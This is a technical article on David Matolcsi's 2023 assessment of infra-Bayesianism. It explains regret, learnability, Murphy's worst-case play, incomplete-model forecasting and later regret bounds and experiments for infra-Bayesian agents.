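# David Matolcsi's 2023 assessment of infra-Bayesianism's performance guarantees

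## The question Matolcsi asked and the classical guarantees behind it

Infra-Bayesianism is a mathematical theory of agents that learn about an unknown world while acting in it. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel introduced it in August 2020. Its main purpose is to prove that such an agent does well even when none of its hypotheses describes the world correctly. Ordinary Bayesian learning theory provides few guarantees in that case. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis specifies some features of the world and leaves the rest open, and the agent plans for the worst case that the hypothesis allows.

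David Matolcsi's *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (2023) assesses how far the theory had come towards that purpose. Matolcsi had studied infra-Bayesianism on a scholarship from SERI MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and posted the assessment on the forum LessWrong on 28 February 2023. Matolcsi's wider doubts are in a less technical companion, "A mostly critical review of infra-Bayesianism", posted in the same minute. The post on guarantees compares what can be proved about an agent in a general environment using infra-Bayesianism and using classical learning theory. The theorems come from the academic literature and Kosoy's writings, while the later examples, which test the limits of infra-Bayesian learning, are Matolcsi's own. Matolcsi concluded that the general guarantees were "pretty weak", but thought it plausible that the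 theory brings the problem closer to a solution.

### Regret and learnability

In the classical set-up an agent and an environment take turns. On each turn the agent takes an action from a finite set $A$, and the environment returns an observation from a finite set $O$. An environment is a rule giving the probability of each next observation, given the history of actions and observations so far. A policy is the matching rule for the agent's next action:

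$$e : (A\times O)^*\times A \to \Delta O, \qquad \pi : (A\times O)^* \to \Delta A.$$

Here the star stands for finite sequences, and $\Delta O$ for the set of probability distributions over $O$. Each turn $t$ costs the agent a loss $\ell(t)$, which stays within fixed bounds. Since the agent may go on for ever, later turns have to count for less, or every policy would run up an infinite total. With a discount rate $\gamma$ below 1, the overall loss is

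$$L_\gamma = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\ell(t).$$

The factor in front makes the weights add up to 1, so $L_\gamma$ is a weighted average of the per-turn losses. The agent's effective lifespan is about $1/(1-\gamma)$ turns, or 100 turns at $\gamma = 0.99$.

A low loss may only mean that the environment is an easy one. The standard measure of a policy is therefore its regret, the loss it incurs minus the smallest loss that any policy could incur in the same environment:

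$$R(\pi,e,L_\gamma) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi,e}[L_\gamma] - \min_{\pi^*}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*,e}[L_\gamma].$$

The minimum runs over all policies, including ones that only somebody who already knew $e$ would pick. The agent does not know $e$. It has a hypothesis class $\mathcal{H}$, a set of environments in all of which it is supposed to do well, and $\mathcal{H}$ is learnable if some family of policies $\pi_\gamma$, one for each discount rate, satisfies

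$$\lim_{\gamma\to 1} R(\pi_\gamma,e,L_\gamma)=0 \quad\text{for every } e\in\mathcal{H}.$$

As $\gamma$ approaches 1 the lifespan grows without limit, and a thousand turns of trial and error come to cost almost nothing.

Some mistakes, however, are permanent. Gelb (2025), in *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism*, borrows an environment from the AI theorist Marcus Hutter in which a first move to the left leads to heaven, with loss 0 on every turn, and a first move to the right leads to hell, with loss 1 on every turn. If the class also contains the mirror-image environment, where left leads to hell and right leads to heaven, a policy that starts to the left with probability $q$ has regret $1-q$ in the first environment and $q$ in the second. These add up to 1 at every discount rate, so they cannot both go to zero, and the pair is not learnable.

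The wrong first move here is a trap, an action with irrevocable bad consequences. Matolcsi uses the same pair and remarks that the real world is full of traps, most obviously death. Neither classical nor infra-Bayesian learning theory explains well what an agent should do when there are traps, and infra-Bayesianism isn't meant to. The comparison between the two theories therefore covers only learnable classes.

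A bandit, named after the slot machine, is an environment in which the probabilities of the next observation depend only on the current action. An agent can learn a class of bandits by usually playing the action with the lowest average loss so far and trying the others less and less often, but never stopping. The averages settle by the law of large numbers, and the experiments add less and less to the agent's average loss as they become rarer. This argument covers finite classes, and a simple theorem extends it to countable ones. A countable class is learnable whenever all its finite subsets are, because an agent with a longer lifespan can use a policy that handles a larger subset.

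The other class consists of partially observed Markov decision processes, or POMDPs. In a POMDP, the current state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of the next state, but the agent sees only an observation that the state produces, not the state itself. A POMDP is communicating if, for any two states, some policy leads from the first to the second with probability 1. This rules out traps, since the agent can get back from every state. Any class of communicating POMDPs with finitely many states is learnable.

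Many different families of policies may learn the same class. One way to single out a best one is to use a prior $\zeta$, which assigns a probability to each environment in the class. The Bayes-optimal policy minimises the average loss $\mathbb{E}_{e\sim\zeta}\mathbb{E}_{\pi,e}[L_\gamma]$. If a countable class is learnable and the prior gives every member positive probability, the Bayes-optimal policies learn it. This is because some family of policies drives the regret to zero in every environment, and hence also the prior-weighted average regret. The Bayes-optimal policies have an average regret no higher than that family's. Their regret in a single environment $e$ is at most $1/\zeta(e)$ times their average, so it goes to zero too.

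Finding the Bayes-optimal policy is usually computationally intractable, but practical low-regret algorithms exist. Matolcsi therefore looks first for guarantees that hold for every low-regret policy, and turns to Bayes-optimal policies only where those guarantees fail.

### When the true environment is not in the class

All of these results concern the realizable setting, where the true environment is in the hypothesis class. The theory offers a lot in this setting. Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, cites the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, by which a Bayesian agent that gives the truth any positive prior probability eventually makes good predictions about what happens under the policy it follows.

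This condition is a problem because the world is much too big to fit into the agent as a hypothesis. The world also contains the agent, and Matolcsi points out that an agent with a perfect model of itself could look up what the model predicts and do the opposite. Gelb makes the related point that an agent cannot specify a hypothesis of greater computational complexity than its own.

A commenter on Gelb's post doubted that this last point matters, since learning need not involve running the hypotheses. Suppose an unknown function takes a graph and returns either the size of its largest clique (a set of points all joined to one another) or the size of its largest independent set (a set of points with no two joined). Both are infeasible to compute for large graphs in general. But one question is enough to identify the function, because a graph of $n$ points that are all joined gives $n$ in the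 first case and 1 in the second. A reply granted the example but called such cases contrived. The reply seems right for an agent in the physical world, since it is very unlikely that anybody could write down a class that is feasible to learn and also contains an exact description of the universe.

A predictor can sometimes leave the true hypothesis out of those it considers without harm. Gelb considers a predictor that assumes coin flips are independent tosses of one biased coin. If heads and tails alternate, it settles on a probability of one half, which is the best approximation it has. But if the flips come in blocks of doubling length (one head, two tails, four heads and so on), its probabilities never settle, and at the end of each long block it gives a probability of about two thirds to the side that will be absent throughout the next block.

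Matolcsi's first example shows that an agent with very low regret inside its hypothesis class can do as badly as possible outside it. Action X has a loss of 0 and action Y has a loss of 1, whatever the observation. The environment is oblivious, meaning its observations do not depend on the agent's actions. The hypothesis class contains only bandits. The agent's policy is to play Y as long as the observations read 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, and to play X forever after the first departure from that pattern.

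No bandit is likely to keep up the pattern for long. If Y yields 0 and 1 with probability one half each, the pattern survives $k$ observations with probability $2^{-k}$, and the regret is

$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\frac{\gamma^k}{2^k}=\frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma/2},$$

which is about 0.02 at $\gamma=0.99$ and goes to zero as $\gamma$ goes to 1. Matolcsi treats this fair coin as the worst case. It is not quite the worst, because the pattern begins with a 0: a bandit that yields 1 about 27% of the time pushes the regret to 0.021. But no bandit pushes it above $2.16\,(1-\gamma)$, so the policy does learn the class of bandits.

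In an environment that really does produce 0, 1, 0, 1 forever, the same policy plays Y on every turn. Its loss is 1, the maximum, while always playing X would give a loss of 0. Matolcsi calls the alternating sequence a failure mode, a pattern of observations on which an otherwise good policy acts badly. A policy can fail this way even if the environment is a little noisy. Matolcsi describes a variant that plays Y as long as, after $n$ observations, the numbers of 0s and 1s differ by at most $\sqrt{n}$ and no more than $\sqrt{n}$ neighbouring pairs are equal. These conditions are also vanishingly unlikely to hold in any bandit environment.

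Widening the class to finite-state communicating POMDPs removes this failure, since a very small POMDP produces the alternating sequence. But other regular sequences, such as one that marks the square-free numbers, still cause the same kind of failure.

Matolcsi admits that the policy is contrived and that it is hard to see why an agent would come to have it. This objection to the example has some force, but it relies on the hope that training tends not to produce such policies, because the regret bound by itself permits them.

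A Bayes-optimal policy would do better here. Matolcsi shows that if the class contains only oblivious environments, and at least one of them gives every finite sequence of observations a positive probability, such a policy never takes an action that is worse than some other action under every possible observation. Switching to the better action would lower the loss without changing later observations. This argument fails if the class also contains environments that react to the agent, because switching might then affect what the agent observes later. Matolcsi constructs a prior under which false promises in Morse code keep a Bayes-optimal agent on the worse action for much of its life.

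### Whether a natural prior helps

That prior is contrived as well, which raises the question of whether a more natural one would be safe. The usual candidate is Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that favours simple explanations. It gives each string $x$ of bits the weight $M(x)$, the sum of $2^{-\text{length}}$ over all programs whose output begins with $x$, and predicts the next bit $b$ with probability

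$$\frac{M(xb)}{M(x0)+M(x1)}.$$

If a computable probability distribution generates the sequence, these predictions converge to the true probabilities. For other sequences that theorem is silent.

In *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) studied sequences that are only partly regular. In Matolcsi's version of their problem, every even bit is 0, while the odd bits are arbitrary and may be uncomputable. A person would soon notice the pattern, and Solomonoff induction also learns it, in the sense that the probability it gives to 0 on the even bits converges to 1. Lattimore and colleagues proved this kind of convergence for any computable rule that correctly predicts some of the bits and makes no prediction about the others.

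In outline, they cut off the output of every program that breaks the rule at its first violation. These truncated programs can give a string only a limited weight, and along any infinite sequence that weight becomes negligible compared with $M$. The probability of the wrong bit therefore tends to zero.

The result requires dividing by $M(x0)+M(x1)$, which is less than $M(x)$ because some programs halt or loop without printing another bit. Many researchers divide by $M(x)$ instead for convenience, but convergence can then fail even for a sequence in which each even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it.

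The published argument also had a gap, because its claim that the weight becomes negligible rested on a private communication from 2010. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, found no public version of the proof. They instead used a game between two players who distribute weight over strings, and obtained the first rates of convergence. For a rule that a program of length $k$ can check, the squared errors on the predictable bits add up to at most a constant times $k^4\,4^k$. Because this sum is finite, the errors converge to zero, so the result for deterministic rules no longer depends on the unpublished proof.

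The sum of the errors without squaring can be unbounded. For some rules, the total over $N$ bits can reach the order of $\log N/(\log\log N)^2$. This rules out the bound Lattimore and colleagues had hoped for, which was proportional to the complexity of the rule. But when the whole sequence is computable, the total error is at most about $0.7$ times the length of the program that generates it, plus a constant.

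Matolcsi then changed the example so that each even bit is 0 with probability 80%, independently of all the others, and asked whether the predictions converge to 80%. This is a special case of an open question in the 2011 paper, and Matolcsi guessed that the answer was yes but hard to prove. The question is still open for ordinary Solomonoff induction, but *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) answers it for a related method.

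A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that programs can query about the output probabilities of other programs with access to the same device. It answers at random when any definite answer would lead to a contradiction. With such an oracle, a program can compute the ideal predictor's forecasts to any accuracy, and any hypothesis computed from those forecasts stays within the class that the predictor learns from. Kusum's proof therefore uses a hypothesis in this class that follows the 80% rule on the even bits and copies the predictor's own forecasts on the odd ones. On any sequence, the predictor does worse than this hypothesis by at most a fixed amount. The two agree on every odd bit, so the whole difference comes from the even bits, and the predictor's errors there must go to zero. The expected sum of their squares is at most $\tfrac{1}{2}(K+C)\ln 2$, where $K$ is the length of the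 shortest description of the rule and $C$ is a constant.

The argument does not apply to the ordinary method. No program can compute that method's forecasts to a known accuracy, so a hypothesis that copies them might not be in the class. Kusum states that the original question remains unresolved.

### A forecaster that learns partial models

Solomonoff induction has only complete hypotheses, each of which assigns a probability to every bit, and proving that a mixture of them learns a partial rule is hard. Six years before Matolcsi's post, Kosoy (2017), in *Forecasting using incomplete models*, used the partial rules themselves as hypotheses. Each is represented by an incomplete model, which is a convex set of probability distributions over infinite sequences of observations. "Every even bit is 0" corresponds to the set of all distributions that assign it probability 1, whatever they imply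 about the odd bits.

The main theorem starts from any countable collection of incomplete models. There is a forecaster such that, if the true distribution belongs to a model $\mathcal{M}$ in the collection, then with probability 1

$$\lim_{n\to\infty} d_n\big(F_n(x_{:n}),\,\mathcal{M}_n(x_{:n})\big)=0.$$

Here $F_n(x_{:n})$ is the forecast after the first $n$ observations, $\mathcal{M}_n(x_{:n})$ is the model updated on them, and $d_n$ measures the distance between a forecast and a set of distributions. The forecasts thus converge to every true model in the collection, and several may be true at once. An adversary may choose the true distribution from the model, even in response to the forecasts. Kosoy calls this setting "partially realizable".

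The forecasts are the prices in an imaginary betting market. Each incomplete model has its own gamblers, whose bets are profitable on average if the model is true and the prices conflict with it. A fixed-point theorem shows that there are prices at which all the gamblers together make no net profit, so no single gambler can win more than a bounded amount. If a model were true and the forecasts kept conflicting with it, one of its gamblers would win without limit, which the bound rules out.

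The rule that even bits are 0 with probability 80% is also an incomplete model, so a forecaster with that model in its collection is certain to learn the rule. Nobody has yet proved the same of ordinary Solomonoff induction. The theorem gives no rate of convergence and does not address how much computation the forecaster needs. It also covers only prediction. Kosoy's forecaster takes no actions, so it never has to give anything up to find something out. The laws of infra-Bayesianism extend the same idea to an agent whose actions affect what it observes.

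## Infra-Bayesian laws and the classes of them that can be learned

A law uses credal sets to constrain how the world may respond to the agent's actions. A credal set is a closed convex set of probability distributions, any of which may be the true one. "Rain has a probability between 20% and 40%" describes a credal set, and so does "rain has a probability of 30%", which allows only one distribution.

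Matolcsi works with laws that have the form of a POMDP. Such a law has a set $S$ of hidden states, an initial state, a function $b:S\to O$ that gives the observation in each state, and a transition rule

$$T:S\times A\to\Box S,$$

where $\Box S$ stands for the set of credal sets over $S$. If the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, some distribution in $T(s,a)$ determines the next state $s'$, and the agent sees only $b(s')$. An ordinary POMDP is the special case in which every credal set contains a single distribution. The general case is called an infra-POMDP.

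A law gives no probabilities to the distributions inside a credal set, so the agent can't average over them. It plans for the worst case instead. Infra-Bayesians picture this worst case as Murphy, an imagined adversary who knows the agent's policy and picks the worst outcome that the law allows. The expected loss of a policy $\pi$ under a law $\Theta$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\Theta(\pi)}[L_\gamma]=\max_{\psi}\mathbb{E}_{\pi,\psi}[L_\gamma].$$

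Here $\psi$ runs over Murphy's strategies, each of which selects a distribution from $T(s,a)$ on every turn, given the history and the hidden state. The regret is

$$R(\pi,\Theta,L_\gamma)=\mathbb{E}_{\Theta(\pi)}[L_\gamma]-\min_{\pi^*}\mathbb{E}_{\Theta(\pi^*)}[L_\gamma].$$

Murphy responds to $\pi$ in the first term and to $\pi^*$ in the second. The second term is therefore the best guarantee available to an agent that knows the law but not what Murphy will do. Learnability is defined as before, with this regret in place of the classical one. Every ordinary environment is also a law, so the heaven-and-hell pair remains unlearnable.

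### Playing against Murphy

The simplest laws are infra-bandits, which assign each action a fixed credal set over the next observation. Matolcsi's example has three possible observations. Action X gives observation 1 with a probability between 17% and 31%, and action Y makes observations 2 and 3 equally likely.

Suppose that observation 1 carries a loss of 1 and the others carry none. After X, Murphy can make the probability of observation 1 at most 31%, for an expected loss of 0.31. Y only requires observations 2 and 3 to have the same probability, which may be zero, so Murphy can then produce observation 1 with certainty, for a loss of 1. The agent should therefore play X. If observation 2 carried the loss instead, the agent should play Y, because Murphy could give observation 2 a probability of 83% after X but only 50% after Y.

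An agent that doesn't know the law has to learn from experience, and Murphy can make that experience misleading. Suppose that, under the first set of losses, an agent tries each action 100 times and then always takes the one with the lower average loss. Murphy can avoid observation 1 after Y during the trial period, so that Y seems to cause no loss, and produce it on every turn afterwards. The agent then loses 1 per turn when it could have guaranteed 0.31, so its regret stays near 0.69 however long it lives.

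The remedy is to keep counting. Matolcsi's proof reuses the policy that learns ordinary bandits, which plays the action with the lowest average loss so far except in scheduled trials that grow rarer but never stop. To see why it also works against Murphy, write

$$c_a=\max_{\theta\in B(a)}\mathbb{E}_{o\sim\theta}[\ell(a,o)]$$

for the worst-case loss of action $a$, where $B(a)$ is its credal set. Let $a^*$ be an action for which this is smallest, and $c$ its value. Always playing $a^*$ guarantees an expected loss of at most $c$. No policy guarantees less, because Murphy can always use the worst distribution for the action just taken.

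Each time the agent plays $a^*$, its expected loss is at most $c$, whatever has happened before. The schedule ensures that the total number of times it plays $a^*$ keeps growing. So for any $\varepsilon>0$, the average loss from $a^*$ eventually stays below $c+\varepsilon$, with probability approaching 1 as $\gamma$ goes to 1. (The posted proof mistakenly has $\gamma$ going to 0 and $c-\varepsilon$ at this step.) Murphy's choices may depend on the past, so the law of large numbers for independent draws does not apply. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, points out that Azuma–Hoeffding, a standard inequality for dependent sequences, can be used instead with only slightly worse bounds.

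Outside the scheduled trials, the agent plays another action only while that action's average loss is no higher than that of $a^*$, and so at most $c+\varepsilon$. Murphy can still lure the agent to Y, but only by first allowing it low losses there. After 69 turns without loss on Y, Murphy can impose the full loss on about 31 turns before Y's average reaches 0.31 and the agent returns to X. The average over those 100 turns is what X guarantees. The scheduled trials take up a vanishing share of the agent's lifetime, so its overall loss is at most $c+\varepsilon$ in the limit. Since $\varepsilon$ can be arbitrarily small, the regret goes to zero. The policy doesn't depend on the hypothesis class, so it learns every class of infra-bandits with the given actions and losses.

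Kosoy proved a more general theorem, which Matolcsi cites without the proof, that any class of communicating infra-POMDPs with finitely many states is learnable. "Communicating" here means that for any two states, the agent has a policy that leads from the first to the second with probability 1, whatever Murphy does within the law. This condition is stronger than the classical one. If a law lets a stuck door open with any probability between 0 and 1 at each push, Murphy can keep it shut forever, so the law is not communicating unless it offers another way through. If the probability has to be at least 10%, the agent will eventually get through.

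The infra-Bayes-optimal policy for a prior $\zeta$ over laws minimises $\mathbb{E}_{\Theta\sim\zeta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\Theta(\pi)}[L_\gamma]$. Like Bayes-optimal policies, it learns any countable learnable class if the prior gives every member non-zero probability, but it is usually intractable to compute.

### How fast an agent can learn

These theorems leave open how long learning takes. Matolcsi could refer only to an unpublished paper by Kosoy, with bounds for infra-bandits similar to the classical ones, and did not pursue the matter because the exact rates made no difference to the examples in the post. Published bounds now exist for several kinds of law. They usually use rewards instead of losses and a fixed number of turns $T$ instead of a discount rate:

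$$R_T=T\,V^*-\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t\Big],$$

where $V^*$ is the highest expected reward per turn that an agent could guarantee if it knew the true law. A bound of order $\sqrt T$ means that the average shortfall per turn shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$, so making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many turns.

With finitely many actions, this rate follows from older work. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, note that such infra-bandits reduce to adversarial bandits, in which an opponent may change the rewards on every turn. Exp3, a standard algorithm, falls behind the best fixed action in hindsight by at most $\sqrt{mT}$ for $m$ actions, up to logarithmic factors. The action with the best guarantee would have earned at least $V^*$ per turn on average, so the same bound limits how far Exp3 can fall behind $V^*$.

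The best policy in hindsight is too demanding a standard once actions have lasting effects. *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2020) considers an agent that plays $K$ episodes of $H$ steps each against an opponent whose moves it can't see. In one of its games, which works like a combination lock, the agent earns the high reward only if it gets all $H$ binary choices right, and the opponent randomises the intermediate states so that they give no clue. Competing with the best policy in hindsight then means searching through $2^H$ combinations, and the regret grows in proportion to $K$ until $K$ is of the order of $2^H$, which is about a billion episodes when $H = 30$.

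Tian and colleagues therefore compare the agent with the minimax value of the game, the most it could guarantee against any opponent. If the game has $n$ states and the agent has $m$ actions, their algorithm's regret is at most

$$\tilde O\big(H^2(nm)^{1/3}K^{2/3}\big)$$

for large $K$, where $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithmic factors. The bound does not depend on how many moves the opponent has, and the algorithm is computationally efficient. It keeps an optimistic estimate of the value of each state and gives extra weight to recent experience. With the weights that an earlier version used for self-play, the bound would have been linear in $K$ and so useless.

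Their motivation was learning in multiplayer games. Kosoy reads the result as essentially a regret bound for episodic infra-MDPs, which are infra-POMDPs whose states the agent can see. This reading is sound because the hidden opponent has the same role as Murphy. Each of the opponent's possible strategies produces one of the distributions over next states that a law would allow.

### Infinitely many actions

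The bound of Tian and colleagues grows with the number of actions, so it doesn't help when the agent sets a continuous quantity such as a dose or a duration. Kosoy gives the example of a city that adjusts its traffic lights every day. The residents of one neighbourhood take a fixed expected number of trips, but they split them unpredictably between the beach and the cinema, perhaps in response to the lights. Ordinary bandits don't fit, because the split follows no fixed distribution. The usual results for adversarial bandits with infinitely many actions don't apply either, because they require the reward to vary regularly with the action, and drivers may change their behaviour abruptly when a light's duration passes some threshold. But the total number of trips still satisfies a simple equation that an agent can learn.

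In this framework, each hypothesis consists of linear equations that the average outcome of each action must satisfy. The learner keeps the set of hypotheses that fit the data so far, picks the one that promises the highest guaranteed reward, and plays the best action for it. If the reward is as good as promised, the learner has lost nothing. If it is lower, the outcomes conflict with the hypothesis, and the learner can narrow the set. For hypotheses from a $Z$-dimensional space, each with $W$ independent equations, Kosoy proves the bound

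$$R_T=\tilde O\big(\rho\,\sigma^{-1}Z^2\,W^{5/6}\sqrt T+Z^2C\big),$$

where $C$ is the difference between the highest and lowest possible rewards.

The parameters $\rho$ and $\sigma$ have no counterpart in the classical theory. The first, a generalised condition number, is the largest size of any hypothesis in a suitable norm. The second is a generalised sine. It measures how steeply the flat space of solutions to the equations cuts through the set $D$ of possible outcomes. For a solution space $U$ it is

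$$\inf_{p\in U\setminus D}\frac{\mathrm{dist}(p,D)}{\mathrm{dist}(p,U\cap D)},$$

and $\sigma$ is the smallest such value over all actions and hypotheses. If $U$ only grazes the edge of $D$, an outcome can come very close to satisfying the equations and still be far from every outcome that does satisfy them. The learner then needs much more data to notice that its reward is below the guarantee. The thesis also has lower bounds for special cases, which show that some dependence of this kind is unavoidable.

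The use of equations restricts the credal sets to affine ones. If two distributions belong to an affine set, so does every distribution on the straight line through them, including those beyond the two points. Matolcsi's action Y meets this condition because "observations 2 and 3 are equally likely" is an equation. Action X does not, because the line through 17% and 31% continues to 40%, which is outside the set. Kosoy reports that when each hypothesis is an inequality on the expected reward, even simple examples often have poor regret bounds. The infinite-action theorem therefore excludes constraints like the one on action X, although the finite-action results cover both kinds.

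### A general bound

Appel and Kosoy (2025) treat all these cases together in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, a paper at the learning theory conference COLT. Their hypotheses can assign any credal set over observations to each action, and nature may choose a distribution from that set in response to the whole history. An action may also be a complete policy for an episode, with everything that happens in the episode as the observation, so the framework covers episodic problems with states as well as bandits.

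Their agent works from an estimate $\overline M$ of how the world responds to each action. A law $M$ remains a serious candidate if the estimated distributions lie close to ones that $M$ allows. The distance $D(\overline M(a)\to M(a))$ is therefore one-sided: it is zero whenever everything in the estimate is permitted by the law, however much else the law permits. A quantity called the fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient then measures how much the agent may still be missing:

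$$\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon(\mathcal H,\overline M)=\min_p\max_w\Big\{\mathbb{E}\big[V_M-f_{\overline M}(a)\big]\;:\;\mathbb{E}\big[D^2(\overline M(a)\to M(a))\big]\le\varepsilon^2\Big\}.$$

Here $p$ is the agent's distribution over actions, $w$ gives the laws weights that add up to at most 1, and the expectations run over both. $V_M$ is the best guaranteed reward under $M$, and $f_{\overline M}(a)$ is the reward that the estimate predicts for $a$. If $\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon(\mathcal H)$ is the largest value for any estimate, the main theorem is

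$$R_T\le 2T\,\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon(\mathcal H)+\alpha+2T\delta,\qquad \varepsilon=\sqrt{\beta/T}.$$

The number $\beta$ bounds the total inaccuracy of the estimates, $\alpha$ bounds their total overestimation of reward, and each bound may fail with probability $\delta$.

Accuracy and overestimation need separate limits because a law can be true without being precise. Suppose a true law guarantees that an action yields a reward of at least 0.7, and the action always yields 0.8. An estimator that always predicts 0.9 is consistent with the law but always overestimates the reward. Appel and Kosoy solve this with a betting market like the one in Kosoy's 2017 forecaster, plus a pessimistic bettor that profits when the estimates are too high. For a finite class, this gives $\beta=\ln(2|\mathcal H|/\delta)$ and an $\alpha$ of order $\sqrt T$, apart from a logarithmic factor in $1/\delta$.

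The bound is not tight. If the coefficient shrinks like $\varepsilon^{1/2}$, the upper bound on regret grows like $T^{3/4}$, apart from the regret due to estimation, while the lower bound in the same paper grows only like $T^{1/2}$. For $\varepsilon^{1/3}$, the exponents are 5/6 for the upper bound and 3/4 for the lower. Together, the two bounds still show that if estimation errors can also be kept below linear growth, the classes that allow regret of order $T^p$ for some $p<1$ are exactly those whose coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some positive power of $\varepsilon$.

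For the thesis's linear bandits with finitely many actions and observations, the theorem gives a regret bound of $\tilde O\big(Z(\sigma^{-1}+1)\rho\sqrt{WT}\big)$. The dependence on dimension falls from $Z^2$ to $Z$, which matches classical linear bandits. For the episodic problem of Tian and colleagues, the bound is $\tilde O(H\sqrt{n^3mK})$ when the total reward in an episode is at most 1. This class contains laws with inequalities as well as equations.

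The second bound has a better exponent for $K$ but a worse one for the number of states. With rewards on the same scale, and ignoring constants and logarithms, it improves on the older bound only when $K$ exceeds $n^7m$, which is 20 million episodes for ten states and two actions. Appel and Kosoy do not claim computational efficiency, and they leave open whether a polynomial-time algorithm can reach $\sqrt K$ in this setting.

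Kosoy and Pathak found a polynomial-time learner for linear bandits with regret $\tilde O(\sqrt T)$ when the actions and the outcomes each form a Euclidean ball. No learner can improve on $\sqrt T$ by more than logarithmic factors, since the problem includes ordinary linear bandits. The algorithm keeps an ellipsoid that represents the combinations of action and average outcome learned so far. It repeats one action until the average outcome falls too far outside the ellipsoid, then enlarges the ellipsoid, which happens only about $\log T$ times. The researchers' own version achieved $T^{2/3}$, and the AI model GPT-6 Astra improved it to $\sqrt T$.

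Small changes to this problem make it NP-hard, which almost certainly rules out an efficient algorithm. One such change is to replace the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the set of all probability distributions over finitely many observations. So with infinitely many actions and finitely many observations, the regret bounds hold, but there is probably no efficient general way to compute a policy that meets them.

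### Experiments

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee et al., 2026) presents the first implementation of an infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner. It handles stateless problems with finitely many outcomes. The agent stores a finite list of evaluators, each consisting of a weighted probability distribution and a constant, and chooses the policy whose lowest value across the list is highest. When an observation rules out some possible histories, the agent adds their value to the constant, so its later choices stay consistent with its original plan. With a single evaluator, it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent in four test bandits.

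In one experiment, the first of two arms gives a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities may change on every turn. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. It had a lower worst-case regret than Bayesian agents that were certain each probability was at a particular end of its range. The comparison is weak because a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also choose the second arm, which Aryal and colleagues acknowledge. The infra-Bayesian agent also has nothing to learn, because it considers only one law.

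In another experiment the agent does learn. One arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but the agent doesn't know which is which. In a "risky" world, the better arm also has some chance of a reward of −1000. The Bayesian agent has a prior probability that the world is risky. The infra-Bayesian agent has none and plans for the worse of the two cases. The median regrets for agents that always take the action they rate highest were:

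| Share of worlds that are risky | Bayesian prior for "risky" | Bayesian regret | Infra-Bayesian regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| 99% | 1% | 609.6 | 9.6 |
| 1% | 1% | 0.4 | 39.6 |

The infra-Bayesian agent does far better than the Bayesian agent when the Bayesian prior is badly wrong, no better when the prior is right and most worlds are risky, and about a hundred times worse when the prior is right and most worlds are safe. In the last case, its regret equals the reward lost by pulling the worse arm 99 times.

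A third experiment used Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts $10 in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave an open box containing $1. The agent correctly took only the closed box whenever the predictor's accuracy was above 55%. But it knew the payoffs and the accuracy from the start, so this too was a test of planning.

All of these experiments measure regret differently from the theorems. Aryal and colleagues compare the agent with a policy that knows the true world, whereas infra-Bayesian regret compares it with the best guarantee under the law. In the first experiment, always pulling the second arm has zero infra-Bayesian regret. By the paper's measure, if the arms give a reward with probabilities 0.7 and 0.4, the same behaviour has a regret of 0.3 per turn, and the total grows linearly while those probabilities hold.

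## What low regret ensures when no hypothesis fully describes the world

If a policy has low regret under a law, its loss is limited in every environment that obeys the law, including environments that nobody could describe completely. An environment $e$ obeys a law $\Theta$ if Murphy could reproduce its behaviour exactly while staying within the law. It is then one of the strategies open to Murphy, so it can't be worse for the agent than the worst of them:

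$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi,e}[L_\gamma]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{\Theta(\pi)}[L_\gamma]\;=\;V(\Theta)+R(\pi,\Theta,L_\gamma),\qquad V(\Theta)=\min_{\pi^*}\mathbb{E}_{\Theta(\pi^*)}[L_\gamma].$$

The equality rearranges the definition of regret. $V(\Theta)$ is the lowest loss that an agent could guarantee if it knew the law $\Theta$. When an agent learns a class of laws, its regret goes to zero, so in the long run its loss is at most $V(\Theta)$ for every law in the class that the environment obeys. Of these laws, the one with the lowest $V(\Theta)$ gives the strongest guarantee. Aryal and colleagues describe the same idea as a lower bound on the agent's reward.

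In an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan (2022), *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy said the advantage over Bayesian learning is that the environment only has to lie somewhere inside the convex set. Filan asked what the agent would lose by averaging over the set instead. Kosoy answered that any average gives an ordinary Bayesian hypothesis, which has to be right about everything. If a Bayesian agent has a correct hypothesis about the even bits of a sequence but none that fits the odd bits, it may not learn the even bits either.

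For example, suppose that each even bit is 0 with probability 80% and each odd bit is 1 with probability one third. One hypothesis is right about the even bits but treats the odd bits as fair coin flips. Another is right about the odd bits but gives 0 a probability of only 70% on the even bits. For each pair of bits, the first hypothesis loses 0.057 in log-probability on average because of its error on the odd bits, and the second loses 0.026 because of its error on the even bits. A Bayesian with these two hypotheses therefore becomes increasingly confident in the second, typically favouring it by about 10,000 to 1 after 300 pairs, and ends up using the wrong probability of 70% for the even bits. This can't happen if both hypotheses treat the odd bits in the same way, because the odd bits then favour neither. A law that gives 0 a probability of 80% on the even bits and places no constraint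 on the odd bits is true, so the guarantee applies however the odd bits behave.

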